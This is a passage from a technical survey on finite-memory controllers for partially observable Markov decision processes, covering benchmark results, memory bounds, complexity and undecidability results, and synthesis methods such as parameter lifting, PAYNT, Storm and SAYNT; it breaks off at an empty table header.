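A designer can work through every combination of node and observation in advance and store the results in a table. The agent then runs an ordinary finite-state controller, and a model checker can build its induced Markov chain.

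RECAP chooses the representatives from 256 candidate beliefs, mostly collected from simulated runs. It starts with a widely spaced selection and swaps in other candidates whenever this improves a score. Half of the score depends on the reward lost when the controller acts on a representative instead of the true belief. The other half depends on how closely the representatives match the candidates and how well they work as rounding errors carry over into later steps.

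Kutay and colleagues tested RECAP on 11 standard problems, with 3,000 simulated runs for each method. They compared it with five other ways of choosing the representatives, with a sliding window of recent observations, and with a planner that tracks the exact belief and has no memory limit. The figures are average discounted rewards:

| Problem | World states | Bits | RECAP | Best of the five other choices | Sliding window | Exact belief |
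|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paint | 4 | 2 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
| marking | 9 | 2 | 2.73 | 2.58 | 2.56 | 2.75 |
| saci_s12 | 12 | 2 | 14.65 | 14.65 | −4.22 | 14.65 |
| line4_2goals | 4 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| shuttle | 8 | 3 | 32.94 | 28.23 | 0.00 | 32.94 |
| network | 7 | 3 | 272.62 | 275.60 | −108.57 | 290.10 |
| 1d_noisy | 4 | 3 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| query_s2 | 9 | 3 | 355.80 | 355.43 | 247.24 | 356.43 |
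| mini_hall2 | 13 | 4 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.19 | 2.72 |
| 4x4 | 16 | 4 | 3.71 | 1.48 | 0.61 | 3.73 |
| 4x5x2 | 39 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.08 |

On five problems, RECAP matches the exact-belief planner's reward to two decimal places. One of them is shuttle, a docking task where eight nodes are enough. But on 4x5x2, a two-level grid with ambiguous landmarks, the 16-node controller earns less than a third of the planner's reward.

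The memory limit doesn't necessarily cause that loss. On 1d_noisy, RECAP also falls short of the exact-belief planner, but another choice of eight representatives matches it, so the limit itself causes no measurable loss there. A better 16-node controller for 4x5x2 may exist too. On 4x4, where the only signal is reaching the goal, RECAP earns 3.71 and the best alternative with the same number of nodes earns 1.48. All 11 problems are small, and in most of them the controller has about as many nodes as the world has states.

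Kutay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on RECAP's loss, but it doesn't cover these experiments. The proof holds only if the discount factor times a constant Λ is below 1, where Λ measures how much a Bayes update can magnify an error in the stored belief. With their settings, Λ is at least 98, so the discount factor would have to be about 0.01 or lower. A designer doesn't need this guarantee, because model checking gives the exact value of a finished controller.

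### Why sliding windows waste memory

The sliding window does worst on most of these problems, and on shuttle it earns no reward. Shuttle has five possible observations, so storing two past observations would take 25 nodes. A controller with eight nodes can store only one.

Kutay and colleagues construct a problem in which a window of recent readings loses information needed for the best guess. A hidden label is 0 or 1 and is redrawn after at most seven steps. At each step the agent sees how long the current label has lasted, gets a noisy reading of it and guesses its value. The best guess depends on how many of the readings since the last draw were 1. That count runs from 0 to 7, so it fits in eight nodes. A window of three past readings also takes eight nodes. Suppose the readings were 0000001 in one run and 1110001 in another. The current reading and the three before it are the same in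 both runs, so a controller with the window has to make the same guess in both. But the first run has one 1 in seven readings, so the best guess is 0, while the second has four, so the best guess is 1.

A longer memory window doesn't always improve performance. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) describes a world that gives the agent a signal at the start and then enters one of two subsystems. The subsystems require different behaviour but can produce the same observations for any length of time. The best long-run average reward is 5/6, but a controller with a window of any length eventually loses the opening signal and can't average more than 1/2.

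### Randomness as a substitute for memory

Random choice can sometimes replace a second node, as with the office robot that picks its direction at random. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a game in which a player has to keep visiting two places forever. A one-node controller that chooses between them at random succeeds with probability 1.

In other problems the substitute works, but slowly. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that sees nothing and can either wait or commit. The world starts "not ready", and each wait may make it "ready". Committing wins if the world is ready and loses otherwise. No policy wins with probability 1, because the world might still not be ready after any number of waits, but the agent can get arbitrarily close to 1 by waiting longer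 before it commits.

Suppose each wait succeeds half the time. A deterministic controller with eight nodes can wait seven times and then commit, winning with probability 1 − (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.992 in eight steps. A deterministic controller with one node either commits at once and loses or waits forever. But a randomised controller with one node can commit with probability 0.01 at every step. Its chance of winning, *x*, satisfies *x* = 0.99 × (0.5 + 0.5*x*), because after a successful wait it is sure to win eventually. This gives *x* ≈ 0.980, and the controller takes 100 steps on average. To match the eight-node controller's 0.992, it would have to commit with probability 1/255 at every step and take 255 steps on average.

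With discounting, the delay reduces the reward. Suppose a win is worth one point and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy waits three times and then commits, which takes four nodes and is worth about 0.64. The best randomised controller with one node and fixed rules commits with probability 0.19 at each step and is worth about 0.40.

*Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) illustrates another limit of randomness with three states that look the same. A controller with memory can tell one of them from the other two by its previous observation, but a coin toss carries no information about how the agent got there. In the tracking problem, randomness doesn't reduce the loss, because the formula for *D*(*B*) already allows for it.

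### When a finite memory is nearly enough

With discounting, some finite controller always comes close to the optimum. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that for every POMDP and every margin of error, some finite controller also comes within that margin of the best long-run average. This holds even though a long-run average is not discounted and a mistake that the controller keeps repeating lowers it permanently.

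Their proof restarts a good policy in long blocks and works out what the controller has to carry from one block to the next. The controller remembers which groups of starting states could have led to which current states, and there are only finitely many such combinations. Remembering only which states are currently possible isn't enough. In one of their examples, the world alternates between two states at every step, starting in the second with probability 3/4, and the agent earns a point each time it names the current state. Both states are always possible, so a controller that remembers only this averages 1/2 a point per step. If it remembers whether the number of steps so far is odd or even, which takes two nodes, it averages 3/4, the best possible.

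A controller with finite memory can fail completely when the requirement covers an endless run. Suppose the wait-or-commit game restarts after every win, and the agent has to win every round forever. Every finite controller fails with probability 1, because its chance of committing too early never shrinks towards zero. An agent that waits eight times in the first round, nine in the second, ten in the third and so on fails with probability at most 1/256 + 1/512 + … = 1/128. It therefore wins forever with probability above 0.99, but it needs a counter that grows without limit. Chatterjee and colleagues point to published examples in which a controller with unlimited memory succeeds with probability 1 and every finite controller succeeds with probability 0.

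How much memory is nearly enough depends partly on how quickly old information stops mattering. If two agents start with different beliefs and then receive the same observations, their beliefs often converge. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, give a test for this based on

α = (1 − δ(*T*)) × (2 − δ(*Q*))

Here δ(*T*) is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and δ(*Q*) is the same quantity for the sensor. If α is below 1, a belief calculated from only the last *N* steps has an expected error of at most 2α^*N*, out of a maximum of 2. The loss of reward then also shrinks exponentially as the window grows. For example, if δ(*T*) = 0.6 and δ(*Q*) = 0.3, then α = 0.68, and 14 steps bring the expected error below 0.01. With two actions and two observations, a 14-step window takes 28 bits,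 or about 270 million nodes.

The test fails in worlds that change slowly, even when a controller needs little memory to act well in them. In the tiger problem, listening doesn't move the tiger, so δ(*T*) is zero and α is at least 1, no matter how well the agent hears.

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) instead makes an assumption about the sensor and none about how the world moves. It requires any two different beliefs to lead to noticeably different predictions of what the agent will observe, with the difference between the predictions at least *c* times the difference between the beliefs, for some *c* above zero. The expected error from forgetting everything before the last *t* steps is then at most (1 − *c*⁴)^*t* times the number of world states. While the agent in the tiger problem is listening, *c* is 0.7, and the formula guarantees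 an error below 0.01 with a window of 20 growls. That window takes about a million nodes, whereas the running tally that solves the problem exactly takes five. These results prove that a finite memory is enough under certain conditions, but they can greatly overstate how much memory an agent needs.

*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that meet a specification with probability 1 in POMDPs where the agent is certain to learn the true state again and again, for instance because the system occasionally resets and the agent can see that it has. For several classes of specification, the agent only needs to remember which states are currently possible and can ignore their probabilities. With *n* world states, that takes at most 2^*n* − 1 nodes.

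### When the memory has to be enormous

Without such assumptions, a good policy may have no short description. Golowich and colleagues show, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that some POMDPs have no near-optimal policy with a reasonably short description, even if the description can be any program and not just a list of nodes. They also note that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than optimal ones.

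A puzzle shows how a simple world can require a lot of memory. A hidden wheel has 2, 3, 5 or 7 positions, each equally likely, and one position is marked. At step 1 the wheel is one position past its mark, and it advances by one position per step. The agent sees nothing and can press a button once, which wins if the wheel is at its mark. At step 30, wheels with 2, 3 or 5 positions are at their marks, so a controller with 30 nodes can win with probability 3/4. To be certain of winning, the agent has to wait until step 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, which takes 210 nodes. Randomness cannot reduce this number, because the shortest route through the nodes to a press never repeats a node. A controller with fewer than 210 nodes that ever presses the button therefore has some chance of pressing it before step 210. Adding a wheel with 11 positions increases the number of wheel states from 17 to 28 and the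 number of nodes needed for a certain win from 210 to 2,310.

*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) proves a stronger result for the goal of never entering a bad state. It constructs a family of POMDPs in which some policy is certain to stay safe, but any controller that achieves this needs a number of nodes exponential in the size of the problem. A smaller controller, randomised or not, will eventually enter a bad state with probability 1.

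### Can the sufficient size be computed in advance?

For discounted rewards, the loss from a memory limit can be bounded, but the bound is rarely useful. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps is worth less than 1% of the largest possible total. A controller that remembers every observation for 44 steps therefore falls short of the optimum by less than 1% of that total. With two possible observations at each step, it needs about 2⁴⁴ nodes, or 18 trillion.

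For long-run average reward, no algorithm can calculate, for every POMDP, a controller size large enough to get close to the optimal value. If one could, we could list all the deterministic controllers of that size, calculate the average reward of each and take the best. That would approximate the optimal value, but earlier work proved that this approximation is impossible in general. We can still try larger and larger controllers, and we will eventually reach one that is good enough. But we may not be able to tell when we have, because we don't know the optimal value.

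For some classes of problems, an algorithm can first approximate the optimal value and then search until it finds a controller whose performance is close to it. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) proves that this approximation is possible for a class of worlds the agent can't observe at all. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves the same for worlds that reveal their state, although the computation can take exponential time.

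When a controller must meet its goal with certainty, explicit formulas bound the memory it needs. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2014) considers rewards between 0 and 1 and requires the long-run average to be 1 with probability 1. If any finite controller achieves this in a world with |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, one with at most 2^(3|*S*| + |*A*|) nodes does too. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) gives a similar bound, 2^(3*d*|*S*|), for parity objectives, a standard form into which we can convert any requirement in linear temporal logic. Here *d* is the number of priority levels in the converted requirement. Both papers show that exponential memory is sometimes necessary, but a particular problem may need far less than the formulas allow. The wheel puzzle has two actions and 20 states,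 including added states for starting, winning and losing. The 2014 formula allows 2⁶² nodes for it, when about 210 are enough.

The formula also depends on requiring a perfect average of 1. Chatterjee and Chmelík prove that if the average only has to exceed some threshold below 1, still with probability 1, no algorithm can always determine whether a suitable finite controller exists.

A designer who can't calculate the right controller size in advance can still put an upper bound on the loss afterwards. The best value for an agent that sees the full state is much easier to compute than *V*\* and is never lower, so the controller loses at most the difference between that value and its own. In the tracking problem this bound is exact, because an agent that sees the object also earns 10 points. At the junction the bound is too high. A robot that could see the correct direction would always turn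 the right way, so the bound for the three-node controller is 0.104 points, even though no policy that relies on the sensor does better than that controller.

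## Is a good controller easier to find when memory is bounded?

Checking a given controller mostly means solving linear equations, but a developer first has to find a controller worth checking. With two actions and two observations, a deterministic controller with *k* nodes makes 2*k* choices, one for each combination of node and observation. Each choice combines one of two actions with one of *k* next nodes, which gives 2*k* options per choice and (2*k*)^(2*k*) controllers in total. There are 256 controllers with two nodes, 46,656 with three and about 10²⁶ with ten. Even if we count controllers that differ only in how their nodes are numbered as one, more than 10²⁰ ten-node controllers remain. A memory limit makes the number of candidates finite, but we still need a better search method than trying them all.

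### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input in the worst case. Here the input is a POMDP, a specification and possibly a memory limit. Five classes matter, and each contains the ones listed before it:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Checking a given controller is in P.
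- NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku grid, for example, proves that the puzzle has a solution.
- ETR, the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that we can efficiently turn into the question of whether any real numbers satisfy a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities.
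- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it is also in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-complete problems. Researchers have proved that none exists for EXPTIME-complete problems. Undecidable problems lie outside all five classes.

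### Reaching a goal with and without a memory limit

One of the simplest specifications requires the agent to reach a goal state, with no deadline or discounting. Asadi and colleagues compare three versions of this problem. They prove the NP-completeness result in the second row and take the others from earlier work.

| Can some controller... | Any amount of memory | Fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
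| reach the goal with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| get the probability as close to 1 as we like? | undecidable | NP-complete |
| reach the goal with at least a given probability, such as 0.9? | undecidable | ETR-complete |

In the wait-or-commit game, the answer to the first question is no and to the second is yes, even with one node, because the controller can commit as rarely as necessary.

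With a memory limit, the first two questions are in NP because a "yes" answer has a short proof. If a one-node controller reaches the goal with probability 1, so does a controller that chooses evenly among the same actions, because certainty depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The proof can therefore list the actions the controller may take after each observation.

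For the second question, the proof gives each action a rank *r*, and the controller takes that action with probability proportional to ε^*r*. In the wait-or-commit game, waiting has rank 0 and committing has rank 1. As ε shrinks to zero, an action of rank 2 becomes negligible next to one of rank 1, so a checker can work out where the agent ends up by comparing ranks, without choosing a value for ε. Asadi and colleagues show that suitable ranks exist whenever the answer is yes, and that they can be checked in polynomial time.

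For a controller with several nodes, the proof must also include the update rule. The checker treats each pair of world state and memory node as one state of a larger POMDP. This works as long as the number of nodes is at most polynomial in the size of the original POMDP, since otherwise the proof would be too long.

The question in the right-hand column is narrower than the one in the left. In the wheel puzzle, a search limited to ten nodes would correctly find no controller that is certain to win, even though one with 210 nodes exists.

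### Why "finite" is not enough

The threshold question is still undecidable when we consider only controllers with finitely many nodes, which include every controller that anyone builds. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which are POMDPs where the agent receives no observations, so a deterministic policy is a list of actions.

We can see the difficulty by turning a puzzle, Post's correspondence problem, into such a POMDP. The puzzle has several types of domino, with unlimited copies of each. Every domino has one string of 0s and 1s on top and another on the bottom, and the task is to lay out a row in which the joined top strings match the joined bottom strings. For example, if domino A has 1 over 10 and domino B has 01 over 1, then A followed by B gives 101 on both top and bottom. No algorithm can determine for every set of dominoes whether such a row exists.

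In the POMDP, the agent names dominoes one at a time and then stops. The world contains a hidden switch that is initially on with probability ½. Each 0 in a string halves the probability that the switch is on, and each 1 moves that probability halfway towards 1. The final probability is different for every string, so the probability that a two-position switch is on can encode a string of any length.

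A hidden coin toss decides whether the switch follows the top strings or the bottom ones. Let *t* be the probability that it ends up on if it follows the top, and *b* the probability if it follows the bottom. When the agent stops, a switch that followed the top succeeds if it is on, and one that followed the bottom succeeds if it is off. The overall probability of success is

*p* = ½*t* + ½(1 − *b*)

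which is exactly ½ when the two strings match. Now let the world run two independent copies of this process. The agent wins if the first succeeds and the second fails, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). This equals ¼ when *p* = ½ and is lower otherwise. The agent can therefore win with probability at least ¼ if and only if the puzzle has a solution. In the example, A followed by B gives *t* = *b* = 11/16, so the agent wins with probability ¼. If it stops after A, then *t* = 3/4 and *b* = 3/8, and it wins with probability 55/256, or about 0.215.

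Allowing only finite controllers changes nothing here, because every solution is a finite row of dominoes, which a controller can play with one node per domino and one more for stopping. We could try all the controllers with one node, then two, and so on. This search eventually finds a solution if there is one, but otherwise it never ends. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke (2024), in *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games*, point out that finding the best finite controller without a bound on its size is complete for the class of problems with this one-sided property.

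A fixed limit of *k* nodes makes the search finite. A deterministic controller that receives no observations repeats itself forever once it returns to a node, so it can choose at most *k* − 1 dominoes before stopping. There are only finitely many rows of up to that length, but if none of them works, a longer row still might.

The domino argument depends on reaching exactly ¼, but allowing an approximate answer doesn't make the problem decidable. Suppose we are guaranteed that either some list of actions succeeds at least 99% of the time or every list succeeds at most 1% of the time. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* cites a proof that no algorithm can always tell which is true. This also holds when only finite controllers are allowed.

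For some requirements that must hold with probability 1, restricting the search to finite controllers makes the problem decidable. The same paper shows that the question for parity objectives is undecidable with unlimited memory but EXPTIME-complete for finite controllers. Chatterjee and Chmelík prove the same for a long-run average reward of exactly 1. In both cases there is a known bound on the memory a controller needs, so the search can stop there. No such bound can be computed for the threshold question, because we could use it to work out how many rows of dominoes to try before giving up.

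### Hard even with one node

Finding a good controller can still be hard under a very tight memory limit. Bose and colleagues prove this with a game that we can recast as planning a dinner. Each of *n* guests has three wishes, such as soup, no fish and cake, and is satisfied if at least one comes true. One guest is picked at random, but the agent doesn't know which. The dishes then come up in a fixed order, and the agent decides whether to serve each one. The agent reaches the goal if the chosen guest is satisfied.

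The agent can see which dish is next, so it needs only one node. A deterministic policy is then a menu, and the probability of reaching the goal is the share of guests the menu satisfies. Deciding whether some menu satisfies every guest is the same as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. More memory wouldn't help the agent, since it sees the same sequence of dishes whoever the guest is.

Accepting a slightly worse controller doesn't remove the difficulty. If no menu satisfies everyone, the best one fails at least one of the *n* guests, so it is NP-hard to tell whether the best success probability is 1 or at most 1 − 1/*n*. Johan Håstad proved a much stronger result for 3-SAT in the 1990s. When each guest has wishes about three different dishes, a random menu satisfies 7/8 of the guests on average. It is NP-hard to tell dinners where some menu satisfies everyone from dinners where no menu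 satisfies much more than 7/8 of the guests.

### When less memory makes the search harder

*On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) studies the smallest controllers, which have one node and receive no observations. A deterministic controller of this kind always takes the same action, so we can find the best one by trying each action. A randomised one draws its action from the same probability distribution at every step, and finding the best distribution is NP-hard.

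A cube illustrates the proof. At each step the agent picks a corner, and it is penalised if that corner is the same as the previous one or next to it. If it always picks the same corner, it is penalised every time. If it chooses evenly among all eight corners, it is penalised half the time. The best distribution is even over four corners, no two of which are neighbours, and leads to a penalty a quarter of the time. In any network of points, the lowest achievable chance of a penalty is 1 divided by the size of the largest set of points with no links between them. Finding that size is NP-hard, even when every point has exactly three links, as on a cube.

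With two nodes, this problem becomes easy because the agent can alternate between two opposite corners and incur no penalty after the first step. In any larger network, we only have to find two unlinked points. The tighter limit therefore makes the controller both worse and harder to find.

Limiting memory can also make the search harder when the agent sees the full state of the world. Computing the best unrestricted policy then takes only polynomial time, but Vlassis and colleagues note that finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-hard if the action depends only on the node.

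They also connect the search to a question about square roots. Suppose the agent is locked in one of *n* rooms, each equally likely, and doesn't know which. Each room has its own key, the agent tries one key per step, and each step costs an amount that depends on the room. If a one-node controller picks the right key with probability π, the agent needs 1/π steps on average. Leaving out discounting, the best controller picks each key with a probability proportional to the square root of its room's cost. For two rooms that cost 1 and 4 per step, the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, and the expected cost is 4.5. Choosing evenly would cost 5. With room costs *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ, the lowest expected cost is

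(√*c*₁ + … + √*c*ₙ)² ÷ *n*

We have to compare a sum of square roots with a given number to determine whether any one-node controller stays within a budget. Vlassis and colleagues prove the same link between the two problems for discounted costs.

The two sides of the comparison can be extremely close. For example, √999,999 + √1,000,001 falls short of 2,000 by only a quarter of a billionth. When Vlassis and colleagues wrote, researchers suspected that the comparison was in P but had not proved even that it was in NP, although they had known about the difficulty for at least 35 years. A proof that the controller problem is in NP would also have shown that the comparison is in NP. The difficulty with square roots matters less to a developer than the NP-hardness, because it disappears if the budget has a small margin.

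### Where a small limit helps

In a randomised controller, every probability is an unknown, and the probability of a sequence of events is a product of these unknowns. Suppose an agent has to go left in one cell and then right in another that looks the same. If it goes left with probability *x*, it succeeds with probability *x*(1 − *x*). Junges and colleagues showed in 2017 that finding a randomised controller of a given size is equivalent to choosing the unknown probabilities in a Markov chain.

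Those unknowns can form almost any polynomial. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* how to build a chain whose probability of reaching the goal is a given polynomial, shifted and scaled to fit between 0 and 1. The polynomial can even include a negative term such as −*xy*, which equals (1 − *x*)*y* + (1 − *y*) − 1, where everything except the constant is a product of probabilities. Choosing the probabilities is therefore as hard as deciding whether a polynomial with many variables is ever zero, which is why the last entry in the table is ETR-complete. The best values may also be irrational, so a "yes" doesn't always have an obvious short proof. In 2024, Asadi and colleagues called it a major open question whether ETR is in NP.

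But if the number of unknowns is fixed, the problem is in P, however large the world is. With two actions and two observations, a two-node controller has eight unknowns and a three-node controller has 18. This is easiest to see for deterministic controllers, because there are 46,656 with three nodes whether the world has a hundred states or a million, and each takes polynomial time to check. The dinner problem is still hard with one node because each dish is a separate observation and adds an unknown. A memory limit therefore helps most when the agent also has few actions and few distinct observations, although the computation can still grow exponentially with the number of unknowns.

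Limiting memory also makes approximation decidable in problems where it would otherwise be undecidable. For long-run average rewards, Bose and colleagues show that the exact problem is in PSPACE once the number of nodes is fixed. If the controller only has to come within a chosen margin of the target, the problem drops to a class one level above NP, in which the program that checks a proposed solution can use a solver for NP problems.

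### Hard problems with easy cases

These hardness results are about worst cases, and the proofs use POMDPs built to encode a difficult problem. A robot's surroundings may have much more helpful structure. Vlassis and colleagues describe a special case where the best randomised controller that sees nothing is always a deterministic one, so trying each action once is enough to find it.

Experiments also suggest that many problems are easier than the worst case. The 2017 method by Junges and colleagues performed about as well as established POMDP solvers, even though the problem it solves is as hard as choosing the probabilities in an arbitrary chain. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that their search for small controllers is competitive with the best belief-based methods when there is no fixed time limit, and that it finds smaller controllers than existing methods on several models. The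 choice of algorithm matters too. Junges and colleagues noted in 2020 that general-purpose solvers for polynomial constraints were still slower in practice than methods that start with a rough version of the problem and refine it.

A search method also doesn't have to be reliable to be useful, because a model checker can evaluate any controller the search finds. But if a heuristic search finds nothing, the developer can't tell whether the memory limit is too low, the specification is impossible to meet, or the search missed a controller that would have worked.

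## How do search methods build a small controller that meets a specification?

Checking that one controller meets a specification is easier than proving that no controller of a given size does, because the proof has to cover every candidate. The same kind of proof can show that a controller is the best of its size, by ruling out any other controller of that size that achieves a better value. Some search methods can produce these proofs, while others only look for a controller that meets the specification.

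### Solving for the unknown probabilities

Junges and colleagues treat the controller's probabilities as unknowns and solve for values that satisfy the specification. The wait-or-commit game, in which each wait succeeds half the time, is small enough to solve this way by hand. A one-node controller has one unknown, the probability *p* of committing at each step.

The translation creates one chain state for every pair of world state and memory node. It gives a letter to each probability that the controller is free to choose, and the last action gets whatever probability is left over. World states that look the same share the same letters, because the controller can't treat them differently. For the game, this gives:

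| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| not ready | lost | *p* |
| not ready | ready | ½(1 − *p*) |
| not ready | not ready | ½(1 − *p*) |
| ready | won | *p* |
| ready | ready | 1 − *p* |

This is a parametric Markov chain. Each value of *p* turns it into the induced chain of one controller, and every one-node controller corresponds to some value of *p*.

If *p* is above zero, the probability of winning is (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + *p*), and the game lasts 1/*p* steps on average. Suppose the specification asks for a probability above 0.95 and an average of at most 50 steps. The controller then meets the specification when *p* is at least 0.02 and below 1/39, or about 0.0256. Junges and colleagues call a set of controllers that all meet the specification a permissive controller, and it shows how far a probability can change before the specification fails.

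At *p* = 0 the agent never commits, so its chance of winning jumps from nearly 1 to zero. Jumps like this could cause problems for a solver, but Junges and colleagues prove that it can ignore them when the specification requires the probability of reaching a goal without entering a bad state to be above some threshold. If any controller of a given size meets such a specification, so does one of the same size that gives every action a positive probability.

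With more nodes, the update rule adds unknowns, and their number grows with the square of the number of nodes. An exact formula like the one above soon becomes too large to work with. For one network problem, even a single node gave a formula with about a million terms. Junges and colleagues therefore search numerically. One of their two solvers moves a swarm of trial points towards the best values found so far, and the other uses convex optimisation.

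These methods mostly use parameter lifting to prove that no values work. Parameter lifting takes a range of values for each unknown and lets every chain state pick its own value from the range, even where the real controller would have to use the same value in several states. This extra freedom can't make the specification harder to meet, so if the specification still fails, no controller in the range meets it. In the game, if *p* can be anything from 0.1 to 1, the best choice in the "not ready" state is 0.1, which gives a winning probability of about 0.82. That is below the required 0.95, so one calculation rules out the whole range.

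Junges and colleagues tested the approach on seven problems with 16 to 4,885 world states and a time limit of 30 minutes. In a 17-state grid, the agent has to reach a target at the lowest expected cost, and the best cost with unlimited memory is about 4.13. The table shows how long the faster of the two solvers took to find a controller within each cost limit:

| Nodes | Unknowns | Cost limit 5.5 | Cost limit 4.5 | Cost limit 4.15 |
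|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | under 1 s | none exists | none exists |
| 2 | 15 | under 1 s | 4 s | 7 s |
| 4 | 63 | 8 s | 39 s | 64 s |
| 8 | 255 | 69 s | 946 s | 700 s |

A controller with two nodes is enough to come very close to the optimum. Adding nodes never removes a solution, but it makes solutions much harder to find. The number of world states had little effect on the running time.

The proofs can be quick too. In a 16-state loading and unloading task, parameter lifting took less than a second to show that no one-node controller gets the expected cost below 82. The solver took nine seconds to find a two-node controller with an expected cost of at most 10.6, where the optimum is 10.5. But a proof for two-node controllers in a 16-state maze did not finish within the time limit.

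Restricting how the memory can change also speeds up the search. If each node can lead only to itself or to the next node, like a counter, a four-node controller for the maze has 81 unknowns instead of 219. With this restriction, finding a nearly optimal controller took seven seconds instead of 93.

### Ruling out whole groups of controllers

Inductive synthesis, the method Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2022, searches only deterministic controllers, so there are finitely many of each size. Their slippery maze has four actions and six observations, which allows 4⁶ = 4,096 one-node controllers. The search avoids checking them one by one by relaxing the problem, much as parameter lifting does. It lets the agent choose a separate action in every world state, even in states that look the same, and computes the best policy for this easier problem. There are three possible results:

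- If even this policy violates the specification, the search discards the whole group of controllers.
- If the policy happens to choose the same way in all states that look the same, it is a real controller, and the best in the group.
- Otherwise, the search picks an observation where the choices conflict, splits the group by what the controller does there, and repeats the process on each part.

In the maze, the relaxed policy moves right in one cell and left in another that looks identical. The search splits the controllers into those that go right in both cells, those that go left in both, and those that do neither. It eventually shows that no one-node controller is certain to reach the target.

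The conflict also shows where memory would help. The search adds a second memory node for that observation only and starts again. It then finds a second conflict, between up and down at another observation, and adds memory there too. In the third round, it finds a controller that takes 7.17 steps on average, and more memory cannot improve on it.

Adding memory for only some observations reduces the number of candidate controllers. There are 8¹², or about 69 billion, ways to fill in a full two-node controller for this maze. If only two of the six observations can use the second node, the number falls to 8⁸, or about 17 million. Many of these are duplicates that differ only in how the nodes are numbered. The search removes such duplicates by forbidding "left" in one node and "right" in the other, and likewise for "up" and "down", which leaves about 5 million.

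The search can also use one failed candidate to rule out others. When a candidate fails, the model checker looks for a small part of the induced chain that is enough to cause the failure. In one version of the maze, that part depended on the controller's rules for three observations. Every other candidate with the same three rules had to fail too, so the search discarded them all. On a 900-state grid, the standard search found no acceptable controller in 30 minutes, but with this technique it found one in three seconds.

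Andriushchenko and colleagues compared their method with Storm's belief exploration, which plans over the beliefs the agent can reach. In the table, the first two problems maximise a probability of success and the third minimises a cost. An "added node" is one extra memory node for one observation.

| Problem | World states | First good controller | Best controller | Storm's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
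| Grid-av 4-0.1 | 17 | 0.85 with 2 added nodes, under 1 s | 0.92 with 10 added nodes, 874 s | 0.85, 1,913 s |
| Drone 4-2 | 1,226 | 0.93 with no added nodes, 3 s | 0.97 with 2 added nodes, 611 s | 0.92, 1,902 s |
| Rocks 12 | 6,553 | 42 with no added nodes, 3 s | no improvement in 30 minutes | 20, 230 s |

If the search covers an entire group, it returns the best controller in the group or proves that none meets the specification. But most of the results above come from a faster setting that largely ignores actions the relaxed policy didn't choose, which can miss good controllers. Removing duplicates at several observations can also remove the best controller. In a 61-state hallway, the default search found a controller that takes 16.3 steps on average. A search of full three-node controllers, without removing duplicates, found one that takes 14.9 steps on average in 156 seconds.

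### Alternating between controllers and beliefs

Belief exploration has a different weakness. Storm starts from the agent's first belief and works out which beliefs can follow, but there may be infinitely many, so it has to stop somewhere. Beyond that point it assumes the agent switches to a simple fixed controller, and a poor one makes the whole plan worse.

*Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) describes two small problems, each hard for a different method. In the first, the best policy is to repeat the same action forever, which reaches the target in four steps on average. PAYNT, a program that uses inductive synthesis, finds this policy in under a second. Storm explores 1,000 beliefs and produces a slightly worse controller that takes about 4.1 steps. The second problem has only nine reachable beliefs, so Storm solves it easily. PAYNT has to search about 20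 billion candidates and needs 105 model-checking runs to find the best three-node controller, or 23 runs if it is given Storm's policy as a guide.

Their program, SAYNT, alternates between the two:

1. PAYNT searches for a small controller for 60 seconds.
2. Storm explores beliefs for ten seconds and uses PAYNT's controller wherever it stops exploring. The result is a finite controller too, with one node for each explored belief plus the nodes of PAYNT's controller.
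3. If Storm's controller is better, SAYNT records which actions it uses after each observation. PAYNT tries those actions first, and gives each observation at least as many nodes as Storm used different actions there.
4. The cycle repeats until time runs out.

On Lanes+, a problem built to be hard for both methods, the controller Storm found alone took 18,870 steps on average to reach the target, and the one PAYNT found alone took 8,223. Giving PAYNT's controller to Storm once reduced the average to 6,471. Alternating repeatedly between the two methods produced a controller that takes 4,805 steps, which matches a known lower limit and is therefore optimal.

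SAYNT produces two controllers, a small one from the search and a usually much larger one from the beliefs. The table gives each controller's value and then its size. Size is the number of entries needed to write down the action and update rules, so it is larger than the number of nodes. Each program had 15 minutes.

| Problem | World states | Better value | PAYNT alone | Storm alone | SAYNT, from search | SAYNT, from beliefs |
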